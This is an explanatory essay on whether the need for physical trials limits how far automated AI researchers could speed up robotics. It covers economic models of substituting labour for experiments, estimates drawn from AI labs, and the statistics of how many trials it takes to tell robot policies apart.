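# Physical testing cycles as a limit on automating robotics research

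## The claim that physical tests limit robotics research

Robotics research aims to build machines that sense their surroundings and do useful physical tasks, such as picking things up, walking or assembling parts. Much of the work is done on a computer, and AI systems can already do some of it, such as writing code and analyzing results. An automated researcher would be an AI system that formed hypotheses, wrote the code, planned the experiments and interpreted the results with little human help. People disagree about how much such systems would speed up robotics, because a robot still has to attempt the task before anyone knows whether a new idea works.

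*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, repeatedly uses the example of an arm that keeps missing the same grasp. The arm runs a policy, a program (usually a neural network) that turns camera images, joint angles and force readings into the next movement. A researcher looks at the misses and guesses the cause. The gripper may be arriving at the wrong angle, or it may be arriving correctly and the object slips. She changes the policy to suit the guess, for example by adding corrected grasps to its training data. To test the change, someone then calibrates the gripper, puts the object on the table and starts the arm.

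Each attempt is a trial, which roboticists also call a rollout. A person or a second program then does the reset, putting the object back and returning the arm to its starting position. The success check, which determines whether the attempt worked, can be a person watching, a script that reads a force sensor, or a trained model that processes the camera image. Once there are enough results to judge the change being tested, the researcher picks the next change and the testing cycle begins again.

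Making the guess, revising the policy and choosing the next change are thinking steps, while calibrating the gripper, running the trials and resetting the table are physical ones. Checking for success involves both, since a sensor has to take a reading when the gripper closes, but a computer can interpret that reading as fast as its processor allows.

Physical testing speed depends on both throughput, the number of trials completed per unit of time, and latency, the time from deciding on an experiment to having its result. Adding robots can raise throughput without reducing latency. Suppose a trial and its reset together take 90 seconds, and a researcher wants 100 trials before she believes a result. One arm completes 40 trials an hour, so the experiment takes two and a half hours plus preparation and analysis. A second arm doubles the throughput and halves the running time. But if she wants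 to know whether a rubber fingertip survives a month of use, thirty grippers would give her thirty results and the test would still take a month.

Computation can also take up most of a robot trial. Luo and colleagues describe an evaluation by Cai and colleagues of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on real robots. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, the model's deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and one manipulation trial took over an hour. Faster computation would shorten trials like that one considerably. But on other robots in the same evaluation, protective stops and overheating motors ended the trials, and faster computation alone would not keep motors from overheating.

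### A weak version and a strong version

The claim has a weak version, that physical testing slows the gains from automated researchers, and a strong version, that testing sets a ceiling on progress that adding researchers cannot raise.

Take a testing cycle with one day of thinking and one day of physical work. If thinking became instant, the cycle would take one day instead of two, and no further improvement in thinking speed would shorten it. Both versions accept this. They differ over the remaining day. The weak version leaves room for researchers to shrink it, by choosing a more revealing experiment, writing a better reset routine, spreading the trials over more arms or moving some of them into simulation. On the strong version the day of physical work stays more or less as it is, whoever is doing the thinking. (Economists have a number for this, the elasticity of substitution, which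 measures how easily one input to research can replace another.)

*When Bits Hit Atoms*, an essay on AI outside the computer, comes close to the strong version of the claim. Its premise is that "the physical world is rate limiting": more computer clusters won't speed up the laws of physics, and wherever a problem touches reality, the point of contact will always become the bottleneck. The essay has no measurements to support "always", and it needs them because a step that can't be skipped can still be quick enough that it hardly matters.

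Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* states the claim more carefully. It notes that language models had an enormous body of text to learn from, while robots have nothing comparable. Practice is also expensive for robots. A failed attempt at a math problem costs almost nothing, but a failed attempt at driving a car can cost a great deal. Automated researchers could help by designing better training methods and network architectures, but the article warns against assuming that robots would improve as quickly as AI research. Researchers can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but they need expensive feedback from the real world to learn whether an automated robotics researcher has designed a better algorithm.

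This argument would hold even if good ideas for robots were as easy to come by as good ideas for software, because the limit it describes comes entirely from physical testing. Inference Magazine concedes that automated researchers could weaken the argument by building better simulated environments, since some of the feedback would then come from a computer.

The second half of the article is about hardware. Even with perfect simulations and the best possible algorithm for today's machines, robots would still fall short of people at many tasks. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand made by Unitree has 94 sensors. Closing such gaps takes new materials for artificial skin and muscle. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is now paying groups to develop several of them. A capable AI system could propose a sensor layout that balances wiring, flexibility and cost,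 but the magazine considers simulation an imperfect substitute for physically testing how a material holds up under a month of intense use.

The article concludes that very good AI "should minimise, but not totally eliminate, iteration cycles", which is the weak version of the claim that physical tests limit robotics research. The strength of that limit depends on how far AI can reduce the cycles, and the article gives no figure. It says the reduction depends mainly on whether physics simulations can become good enough to settle design questions, such as how best to arrange the magnets in a robotic shoulder when weight, durability and ease of manufacture must be traded off against each other.

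### Kelly's "thinkism" and a reply to it

The general form of this argument is older and applies beyond robotics. Kelly (2008), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made it in *Thinkism* against the Singularity, the idea that a smarter-than-human AI would quickly solve one technical problem after another. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His main example is aging. He argues that no intelligence could work out how a cell ages by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting them requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepts that simulations can run faster than the things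 they simulate, but says that checking them against the real things still takes calendar time.

The collider example illustrates that some knowledge requires an experiment, and the cell example that an experiment on a living thing can't finish before the biological process it studies. Neither example establishes how many experiments a discovery takes, and a better thinker might save the most time by reducing that number. Kelly expects AI to accelerate science, and writes only that the world will "often" set the pace. He was mainly arguing against the idea of an overnight transformation. But he also tells readers that they can relax about seeing the Singularity in their lifetimes, which follows only if the delay is long.

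*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, focuses on the number and speed of experiments. It lists four ways to accelerate them: running each one faster, running it more efficiently, running many in parallel, and choosing the most useful ones first. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. The reply also cites discoveries that came late for no obvious physical reason. For example, people had been making lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone used a microscope to discover cells.

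Not all of these methods apply to the arm at the table. Parallel trials do, though they require more arms and more people to look after them. Choosing better experiments applies completely. Miniaturization, which the reply uses often, mostly doesn't. The reply proposes replacing weights dropped from a tower with a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber, but a policy for picking up mugs eventually has to be tested on full-sized mugs. Researchers also can't speed up each trial very much, because a slipping mug falls at the same rate no matter who runs the trial, and an arm that moves faster is doing a somewhat different task. The reply also imagines a superintelligence whose calendar runs in microseconds, which goes well beyond its own argument, since that argument still relies on physical experiments to verify the models.

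The boundary between thinking and experiment is also less fixed than Kelly's examples suggest. A reader commenting on the newsletter copy of Kelly's essay objected that scientists increasingly work on digital twins, detailed computer models of physical systems, and that experimenting on such a model *is* thinking. The reader granted that the model won't cover everything.

More recently, *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute* (Dsouza, 2026) restates the limit as whether a system can acquire enough bits from the relevant part of the world within a finite budget. A bit is the most that one yes-or-no answer can convey. If the success check on a robot arm reports only "grasped" or "missed", 100 trials yield at most 100 bits, but the researcher can change what each trial reports. Luo and colleagues note that a bare failure label may not distinguish a wrongly angled gripper from a slipping object,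 whereas force measurements or a contact history might. With a force sensor on the fingertip, the same 100 trials could settle a question that the labels alone would leave open. Thinking about what to measure would then replace some further trials, which the strong version of the claim holds is possible only to a limited extent.

### How a robot experiment differs from a software experiment

Software agents that improve their own code rely on convenient experiments. They edit the code, run the tests and keep the version with the better score. Luo and colleagues describe four ways physical experiments differ.

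The outcome check is less trustworthy. For a grasp it depends on sensors, people or trained detectors, and an automatic check misses whatever it doesn't sense. If it labels a failed grasp a success, that grasp enters the training data and the next policy learns to repeat it. Luo and colleagues cite a simulated experiment in which an AI agent saved a faulty success check. The check passed 699 later trials, 91% of which had actually failed. That run finished with a success rate of 4.6%, against 15.5% and 23.6% for two sibling runs without the faulty check. Three runs are weak evidence, and because they were simulated, they also show that bad checks aren't unique to physical testing. Physical testing adds the problem that checks go out of date as the robot improves. A detector that senses only whether the object left the table is adequate for a policy that mostly misses, but it won't register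 the failure when a later policy lifts the object every time and crushes it.

Each robot candidate also takes more resources to test than a software candidate, because it requires robot time, resets and supervision as well as computation, and it wears the hardware. The survey gives the example of a test of whether an AI system that revises robot-training procedures has become better at revising them, which requires training four policies on hardware. At 300 training trials per policy, the number used in one of the studies the survey covers, the test would take 1,200 trials. At the 90 seconds per trial assumed earlier, one arm would need 30 hours of uninterrupted work, not counting trials to evaluate the finished policies or repeats of the test on other kinds of failure. A laboratory can manage 30 hours, but an automated researcher trying a thousand ideas this way would need more than three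 years on the same arm, or a great many arms. Physical testing also slows the researcher's own learning, because an AI system that learns from the record of earlier revisions gains a new entry only after another round of trials.

Practice also changes the conditions of the experiment. Objects move, grippers wear and calibration drifts. A programmer can usually restore a snapshot or start a fresh process. A robotics team can restore yesterday's policy just as easily, but that doesn't mend a broken object. The last trial of a long series therefore runs on a slightly different machine from the first, and an apparent difference between two policies may be partly due to the condition of the gripper. Some of what the robot has learned may still apply after a part is replaced. A new gripper may make an old force threshold useless, for example, while the broader recovery strategy (let go, back off,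 grasp again) still works.

Finally, improving a robot can involve more kinds of changes than improving a software agent. A software agent edits prompts, code, rewards and workflows. A robot may also need changes to its controllers, to its model of how objects move, or to the way the software connects to a particular body. Sometimes the body itself is the obstacle. Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that people had previously tried reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewarded attempts, on walking robots. With conventional motors, "the robot just breaks" whenever it fails to execute a policy perfectly or runs into an obstacle. Kim's springier actuators survived the failures, and he calls the hardware "the enabler" of learned walking. An existing learning method was held back until suitable actuators were available,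 as the strong version of the claim would predict. But someone designed those actuators, and once they existed, failed trials became much cheaper for everyone.

### What depends on the answer

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems automate AI research and so improve faster and faster, predict that capable robots will arrive soon afterward. Inference Magazine observes that most narrative accounts of this kind predict very fast progress in robotics, but that none of those it refers to specifies what researchers would have to solve. They say only that the superintelligent AI would "solve robotics". Their predictions about automated physical labor and explosive economic growth depend heavily on that step.

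The step may be a fair simplification if physical testing slows robotics research only mildly. If the slowdown is severe, there would be a period when AI systems outperform people at every desk job but still need people to build, carry and repair things. In a comment under the article, the blogger Dynomight sketches how that period might go. Superintelligent AI arrives, but there are too few robots, and their hardware isn't good enough to replace people at most tasks, however good their software. Making better robots takes research and factories, and at first humans have to do the physical part of both. Better research leads to better robots, which help build more factories, power plants and computers, and this cycle speeds up until it can run without people. Dynomight expects a substantial delay between the first stage and the last because factories and power plants take humans years to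 build, but reports a fair amount of pushback from readers who think an AI might find some unknown shortcut to powerful robots.

Another commenter doubts that the research is necessary, because a sufficiently general AI could operate existing robots by remote control, as people already do. If the research is necessary, the length of the delay depends on how much the automated researchers can shorten each testing cycle, and Dynomight's scenario has no estimate of that.

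## What more researchers gain when experiments are scarce

A ten-hour testing cycle might consist of four hours of physical work, such as preparing the arm, running the trials and resetting the table, and six hours of thinking. An automated researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person would cut the six hours to 36 minutes. The cycle would then take 4.6 hours, so the laboratory would work about 2.2 times as fast.

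More generally, if w is the physical share of the cycle and thinking becomes k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

In the example, w is 0.4 and k is 10. As k grows, the term (1 − w)/k shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches, but never exceeds, 1/w, which is 2.5. Most of the gain is reached by k = 10, and raising k to 1,000 increases the speed-up only from 2.2 to just under 2.5. Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

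Once thinking is ten times as fast, physical work fills 87% of the shorter cycle, so any large further gain has to come from shortening the physical work. Cutting it from four hours to two would raise the maximum speedup from 2.5 times to 5 times. A laboratory also has to be careful about what it counts as physical, because much of a run may be computation. Deliberation filled about 90% of each run in the GPT-6 Astra trials, so faster computation could shorten a run up to tenfold.

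### How easily thinking replaces experiments

The time formula assumes that a result always takes the same number of cycles, and that each cycle takes the same hours of physical work, however good the researcher is. Economists have a more general formula that lets one input stand in for another:

Y = [a·L^r + (1 − a)·E^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output per unit of time, L is research labor, E is the number of experiments, and a is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much labor counts. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). The higher it is, the more easily extra labor makes up for missing experiments.

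Suppose L and E both start at 1 and a is 0.5, so Y is also 1. The number of researchers then grows 1,000-fold while the number of experiments stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so L^r falls from 1 to 0.001 and output is 1/(0.0005 + 0.5), or about 2. Adding more researchers can't raise it above 2, because the labor term is already almost zero and the experiment term stays at 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, output is √(L × E), which rises about 32-fold. At an elasticity of 2, output rises 266-fold.

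| Elasticity | r | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with 1,000 times the researchers | Limit with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

The time formula is the special case of this one in which r is −1, a is 1 − w, E is 1 and L is k. Anyone who treats the physical share of the cycle as fixed therefore assumes an elasticity of 0.5, and a low ceiling follows from that assumption.

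Only an elasticity below 1 supports the strong version of the claim about physical testing, because otherwise the pace of research has no ceiling. The elasticity must be well below 1 for the ceiling to matter much. At 0.83, the ceiling is 32 times the original pace, and a thousand-fold increase in researchers raises the pace to only a third of that ceiling.

The gain also depends on a, the weight on labor. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimate that about two thirds of research spending at leading AI companies goes to computing power and one third to researchers. At an elasticity of 1, a thousand-fold increase in researchers raises output 32-fold if a is one half, but only tenfold if a is one third. A thousand times as many researchers may also provide less than a thousand times as much useful labor, because researchers working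 in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, includes a parameter for this duplication.

### What AI research suggests about the elasticity

Economists and AI forecasters have been debating how well labor can substitute for computing power in research on AI itself. An experiment in that field is usually a training run, which occupies computer chips much as a robotics experiment occupies robot arms. If labor is a poor substitute, a fixed stock of chips would limit what even an enormous automated workforce could achieve.

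Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, based its pessimistic case on an estimate from American manufacturing that puts the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, if labor and capital are weighted equally, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Estimates from across the economy put the ceiling anywhere from 2 to 100 times the current rate.

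Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, doubts that the manufacturing estimates apply. Economists often estimate the elasticity from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about two-fold, and over that range the formula gives similar answers for very different elasticities. Doubling the researchers raises output 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41-fold at 1 and 1.46-fold at 2. A thousand-fold increase in researchers would double output at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiply it by 266 at 2, but it is hard to tell from such a narrow range of data which elasticity is right. The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster thinkers. Forethought guesses that r for AI research is between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, based largely on conversations with AI researchers about what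 they could do with unlimited help.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee. They estimated that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster, and most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. In the production function, with a at 0.5 and experiments fixed, the low estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5 and the high one to about 0.93. Both are below 1, so more thinking alone can speed up progress only to a limit. At the lower elasticity, a twofold speedup nearly reaches that limit, while at the higher one the limit is far above 20-fold. The interviews can't narrow this range because they record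 only five people's guesses about a hypothetical company.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used companies' purchases to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips replace researchers easily, companies should have bought many more chips per researcher. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power, the ratio should hardly have changed. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, far above the level at which a ceiling appears.

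Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate using the number of near-full-size experiments a company could afford instead of its raw computing power. A company's largest models had grown so much over the same decade that a test at close to full size became more expensive, even as each unit of computing power became cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing.

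Both figures are uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another way, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, while the estimate for near-full-size experiments stayed close to zero. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An incorrect ratio would have little effect on the elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but could make the estimate badly wrong if the true ratio drifted over the decade, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge for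 their second estimate in particular.

Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the 2026 paper with seven others, and it describes the pair's earlier findings as "inconclusive". Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. Because that is expensive, they suggest instead asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both. A robotics laboratory could ask its managers the same three questions, with robots in place of computing power.

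They also estimate, without using a production function, how much research effort rises when AI models gain one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a score that combines many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power if each point raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. That figure is probably inflated, but it comes to only 9% a point when spread over the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained in the relevant period. This measure already reflects any shortage of experiments, so they don't have to estimate the shortage separately.

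### Why the estimates may not carry over to robots

All these numbers come from AI companies or factories, and none of the data sets counts robot trials. Some reasons for optimism about AI research are also weaker when experiments are physical.

AI researchers can try an idea on a small model first, and the dispute over computing power depends largely on how well small tests predict large ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on this mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. Robot trials have no comparable small version. Researchers can start with an easier object or move the trial into simulation, but the policy still has to pass a test on the real task.

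Better algorithms also let AI companies run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought points out that doubling an algorithm's efficiency doubles the number of experiments of a given quality a company can run, so the supposedly fixed input grows. This is only partly true of robotics. A learning method that needs 150 training trials instead of 300 would let one robot arm train twice as many policies in the same time. But each trial would take just as long, and someone would still have to test the finished policies.

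In AI research, a company can use the same chips to run automated researchers or their experiments, so adding researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. In robotics, spare chips can't replace the robot arms that physical experiments need, and the company has to buy or build more arms to run more experiments at once. But adding automated researchers doesn't reduce the number of arms available.

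Whitfill and Wu's version based on near-full-size experiments looks closer to robotics than their other version, because a trial of the real task on the real machine is a full-size experiment. But the elasticity can't be zero in general. That would mean a better researcher could get nothing more out of the same trials, and a researcher who adds a force sensor to the gripper can learn more from each one. A value between 0 and 1 therefore seems more likely for robots than one above 1. This is a judgment from how trials work, and the range still allows both a ceiling of 2 and a ceiling too high to matter.

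One researcher whom Forethought interviewed raised robotics without prompting, as a field severely limited by its supply of real-world data. The researcher suggested that the best use of abundant thinking might be to improve that supply by designing physical laboratories that give rapid feedback, which may look quite unlike laboratories with human staff. In the formula, this means using L to raise E.

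### Experiments that have to follow one another

The production function depends on the number of experiments, not their order. If a laboratory has 100 independent questions and 100 suitable robots, it can answer them all in the time it takes to answer one. But often the result of one experiment determines what the next should be. A series of n sequential experiments takes at least n times the latency of one, however many robots there are. If a fingertip has to survive a month of use, and each design depends on how the previous one failed, testing twelve successive designs takes a year.

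Ho and Whitfill note that the standard economic model of research has no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so in the model a sudden huge increase in researchers would produce almost instant progress. They find that implausible even for software, because experiments take time to finish and some advances may have to come in sequence. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which existing software quality limits how much progress extra research effort can bring at a given moment. This version is more realistic, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

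Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, say that they lack direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back AI research. Their main example is the training run, which can take three months or more. AI developers can avoid part of that wait by continuing to improve a model after its main training. An equivalent for the fingertip would be to inspect the wear after a week and predict the rest. This would avoid most of the waiting, but it requires a model of how rubber wears, and somebody has to check that model against fingertips that have lasted a month.

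Extra robots can sometimes shorten a chain of experiments as well. Suppose a designer plans five month-long fingertip tests in a row, each with two possible outcomes, and knows in advance which design she would try after each outcome. There is one possible first design, two possible second designs, then four, eight and sixteen. With 31 grippers, she could test them all at once and have the answer after one month instead of five. Automated researchers would be good at preparing such a tree of designs. But with ten possible outcomes per test, she would need 11,111 grippers, and testing every planned design at once doesn't help when a fingertip fails in a way nobody anticipated.

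*Think Twice* made the more important reply to Kelly, which is that better researchers may need fewer experiments. The time formula leaves this out because it describes a single cycle. If a researcher thinks ten times as fast, the ten-hour cycle from before takes 4.6 hours. If the researcher also needs only a third as many cycles, the project finishes about 6.5 times as fast, well above the supposed ceiling of 2.5.

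Even in AI research, it is unclear how much of this saving is available. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a better researcher could run more of those and skip the rest. Forethought also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. If that is anywhere near right, how good researchers are could matter more than how fast they think. In robotics, the saving would be especially valuable for slow tests such as the fingertip's, where skipping a round saves a month.

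### Whether the supply of experiments is fixed

So far E has stayed fixed while L grew, but a real laboratory short of experiments would try to run more. When the elasticity is below 1 and researchers are already abundant, output rises almost in proportion to E. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and a thousand times the researchers, doubling the number of experiments would raise output from about 2 to about 4. The ceiling on output rises with the supply of experiments, so the shortage delays further gains for a time that depends on how quickly the supply can grow.

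Some of that growth needs no new robots. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the production function describes only one period and leaves out how accumulated ideas make the same inputs more productive later. The post is about computing power, but the objection also applies to a robot arm. If researchers work out a faster reset, the same arm can complete more trials from then on.

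Beyond that, the laboratory needs more machines. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that if AI labor were abundant and could direct physical work as well as people can, the stock could at first double in about a year with today's physical technology. A tenfold increase would take 20 years at six years per doubling, and a little over three years at one year per doubling.

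Two rough calculations support the one-year figure. American manufacturers own physical capital worth about two years of the value they add, which suggests that capital could reproduce itself in about two years, and Forethought expects AI direction to shorten that. The other calculation is based on a hypothetical humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year by working day and night at twice the average pace. It would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories quickly adds expense that raises the estimate to a year or two, and savings on human planning lower it to about one year. Both calculations assume that robots can already do the work, which is partly what the research is supposed to achieve. Until then, Forethought expects AI systems to direct human workers, and guesses that better-run organizations, more productive workers and a larger workforce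 could together raise physical output about tenfold.

The growth of the world's stock of robots may not limit a research laboratory. Test robots are a small part of that stock, so a laboratory with enough money could buy ten times as many arms long before the world had ten times as many robots. The money could come from progress in AI, as in the loops Cunningham and colleagues include, where more capable AI earns more revenue, which then pays for more experiments. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than improvements in algorithms, though. Extra arms also add few trials without people to set them up and repair them. Forethought itself accepts that some technologies might not speed up until growth in physical production has begun, because they depend on physical infrastructure for experiments.

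Its scenario has a feedback loop in which robots help build more robots. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, deny that robotics research has such a loop. A better chip runs the software that designs the next chip, and a better coding model writes code for its successor. A robot policy only drives motors, they argue, and the robot only moves objects, so neither helps develop the next generation. They compare robots to an Airbus, which engineers can't use as an input to the next airplane. They allow one small exception, which is that data from a fleet can train the next policy, but the fleet collects it in real time. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen are founders of a company building a fleet of test robots for other researchers, so they have a commercial interest in the view that limited access to working hardware holds the field back. They say getting results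 for a new policy on real robots now takes days or weeks, and they hope to cut that to hours.

A better gripper policy doesn't design its successor, but a robot can still help with research by increasing the number of experiments. It can do this by putting a mug back on the table, changing a worn fingertip or assembling another arm. In the production function, this counts just as much as an idea for a better experiment. An arm that needs a person to reset the table may run for eight hours a day. If a second robot could do the resets reliably enough to be left alone overnight, the same arm could run for up to 24 hours a day and complete up to three times as many trials.

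## How many trials it takes to tell two robot policies apart

A robot arm that runs around the clock, with two minutes for each trial and its reset, completes 720 trials a day. Even that many trials can answer very few questions, because each outcome depends partly on luck. A mug may sit at a slightly different angle, the light may change, or the policy may choose its movements partly at random. If an old policy succeeds 80% of the time and a new one 85%, and each gets 20 trials, the new policy will score worse about a quarter of the time. Yet robot evaluations usually use only 20 to 30 physical trials, according to *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026).

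### The sample size for one comparison

Suppose a researcher accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good policies, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the true success rates are p1 and p2, she needs about n trials of each policy, where

n = 7.84 [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The term in square brackets measures the noise, which is greatest for success rates near 50%. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap, and luck alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. Adding 0.84 raises the probability of detecting a real gap from 50% to 80%.

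For success rates of 60% and 80%, the noise term is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 and the squared gap is 0.04, so each policy needs about 79 trials. For 80% and 85%, the noise term falls only to 0.2875 while the squared gap falls to 0.0025, so each policy needs about 900 trials. At two minutes a trial, one robot would need about 5 hours for the first comparison and 60 hours for the second.

| Success rates | Trials per policy | Hours on one robot for both policies |
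|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 79 | 5 |
| 80% and 85% | 902 | 60 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 | 13 |
| 90% and 95% | 432 | 29 |
| 95% and 97.5% | 902 | 60 |
| 97.5% and 98.75% | 1,843 | 123 |

In each of the last four rows, the new policy fails half as often as the old one. Engineers would welcome any of these improvements, but each takes about twice as many trials to confirm as the one before. (The formula is an approximation and becomes less accurate as success rates approach 100%.) As policies improve, the same arms therefore complete fewer experiments a week, and a laboratory has to keep adding arms or speeding up trials to maintain its pace.

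Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared two publicly available policies, Octo and OpenVLA, at putting a carrot on a plate. After 100 trials each, Octo had succeeded 68% of the time and OpenVLA 76%, and none of the statistical tests could determine which was better. The researchers calculate that if those were the true success rates, a reliable answer would take about 500 trials per policy, close to the 490 that the formula gives.

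### A large blinded evaluation

The Toyota Research Institute ran one of the more careful comparisons, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team tested whether a policy learns a task better if it first trains on hundreds of other tasks. They ran 1,800 physical trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition. The operators didn't know which policy they were running. For each starting arrangement of objects, they ran every policy in random order, using a camera overlay to put the objects back in the same place each time. Separate reviewers rechecked about a quarter of the trials and found a discrepancy of 2.3% in the recorded successes.

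Even so, 50 trials per policy can reliably reveal only large differences, such as 50% against 76%. The team could tell the policies' success rates apart on only two of five difficult tasks that were new to the pretrained policy. When the team pooled the results from all five, the pretrained policy was clearly better. Pooling provides more trials per comparison, but it measures performance across all the tasks, so a researcher may still not know whether a change helped with the one she cares about.

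The team's uncertainty estimates also apply only to the policies it tested. Training twice with the same method gives somewhat different policies. A researcher who wants to show that a training *method* is better may have to train several policies with each method and test them all, which adds to the numbers in the table.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a researcher wants to know how reliable a single policy is, and it succeeds in all 50 trials. If its true success rate is s, the probability of this result is s^50, which equals 5% when s is about 0.942. The trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above about 94%. A policy that fails 3% of the time would succeed in all 50 trials more than one time in five.

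After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Showing a success rate above 99% takes 299 consecutive successes, or about 10 hours at two minutes per trial. Showing 99.9% takes 2,995, or about 100 hours. If one trial fails, the researcher needs 473 trials in all to show 99%. The same rule applies to hours of operation without a breakdown, so durability is slow to demonstrate.

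### Sharing the trials among laboratories

Researchers can get more trials by asking other laboratories to run them. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set up a network of evaluators at seven universities who all use the same model of robot arm. When an evaluator requests a test, a central server picks two policies at random without naming them. The evaluator arranges a scene, chooses a task, runs both policies from closely matched starting conditions, and reports how far each got and which she preferred. The server combines these preferences into a ranking.

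The network made 612 such comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, which brought the total to 4,284 trials. Atreya and colleagues used the average scores as a reference. The ranking from paired comparisons came close to the reference after about 100 comparisons, or 200 trials. A conventional evaluation, with 44 trials per policy on 17 fixed tasks, converged about as quickly but to a less accurate ranking, apparently because it covered too few situations.

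RoboArena makes each trial more representative and lets laboratories run trials at the same time, but the total work is about the same because an evaluator gets one comparison for her own policy for each one she runs for the network. Letting evaluators choose any scene also makes it hard to change one condition at a time, as someone investigating a slipping gripper would want to do.

Badithela and colleagues later reanalyzed RoboArena data, allowing at most a 10% chance of any mistake in the ranking. After 5,106 evaluations, the standard version of their method still couldn't tell apart the best five of the seven policies, whose average scores ran from 0.40 to 0.46 out of 1. A variant that concentrates on one pair at a time did separate the first from the fifth. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a ranking can agree well with the reference overall while the order of the closest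 policies remains uncertain, and the reference itself came from a limited number of trials. A researcher trying to improve a good policy slightly needs to distinguish policies that are this close.

### Stopping early and recording more

The sample-size formula requires success rates that nobody knows in advance. A researcher who guesses wrong may run hundreds of unnecessary trials or finish without being able to tell the policies apart. She also can't keep adding trials to an ordinary significance test until the result looks convincing, because each extra check raises the chance of a false positive.

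Sequential tests let researchers check results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence at each check. When Snyder, Hancock and colleagues compared two towel-folding policies with success rates of 56% and 92%, three such tests reached a decision after 17 to 23 of the 50 trials the team had run per policy. These tests save many trials when one policy is much better, but few or none when the policies are close, as with the carrot.

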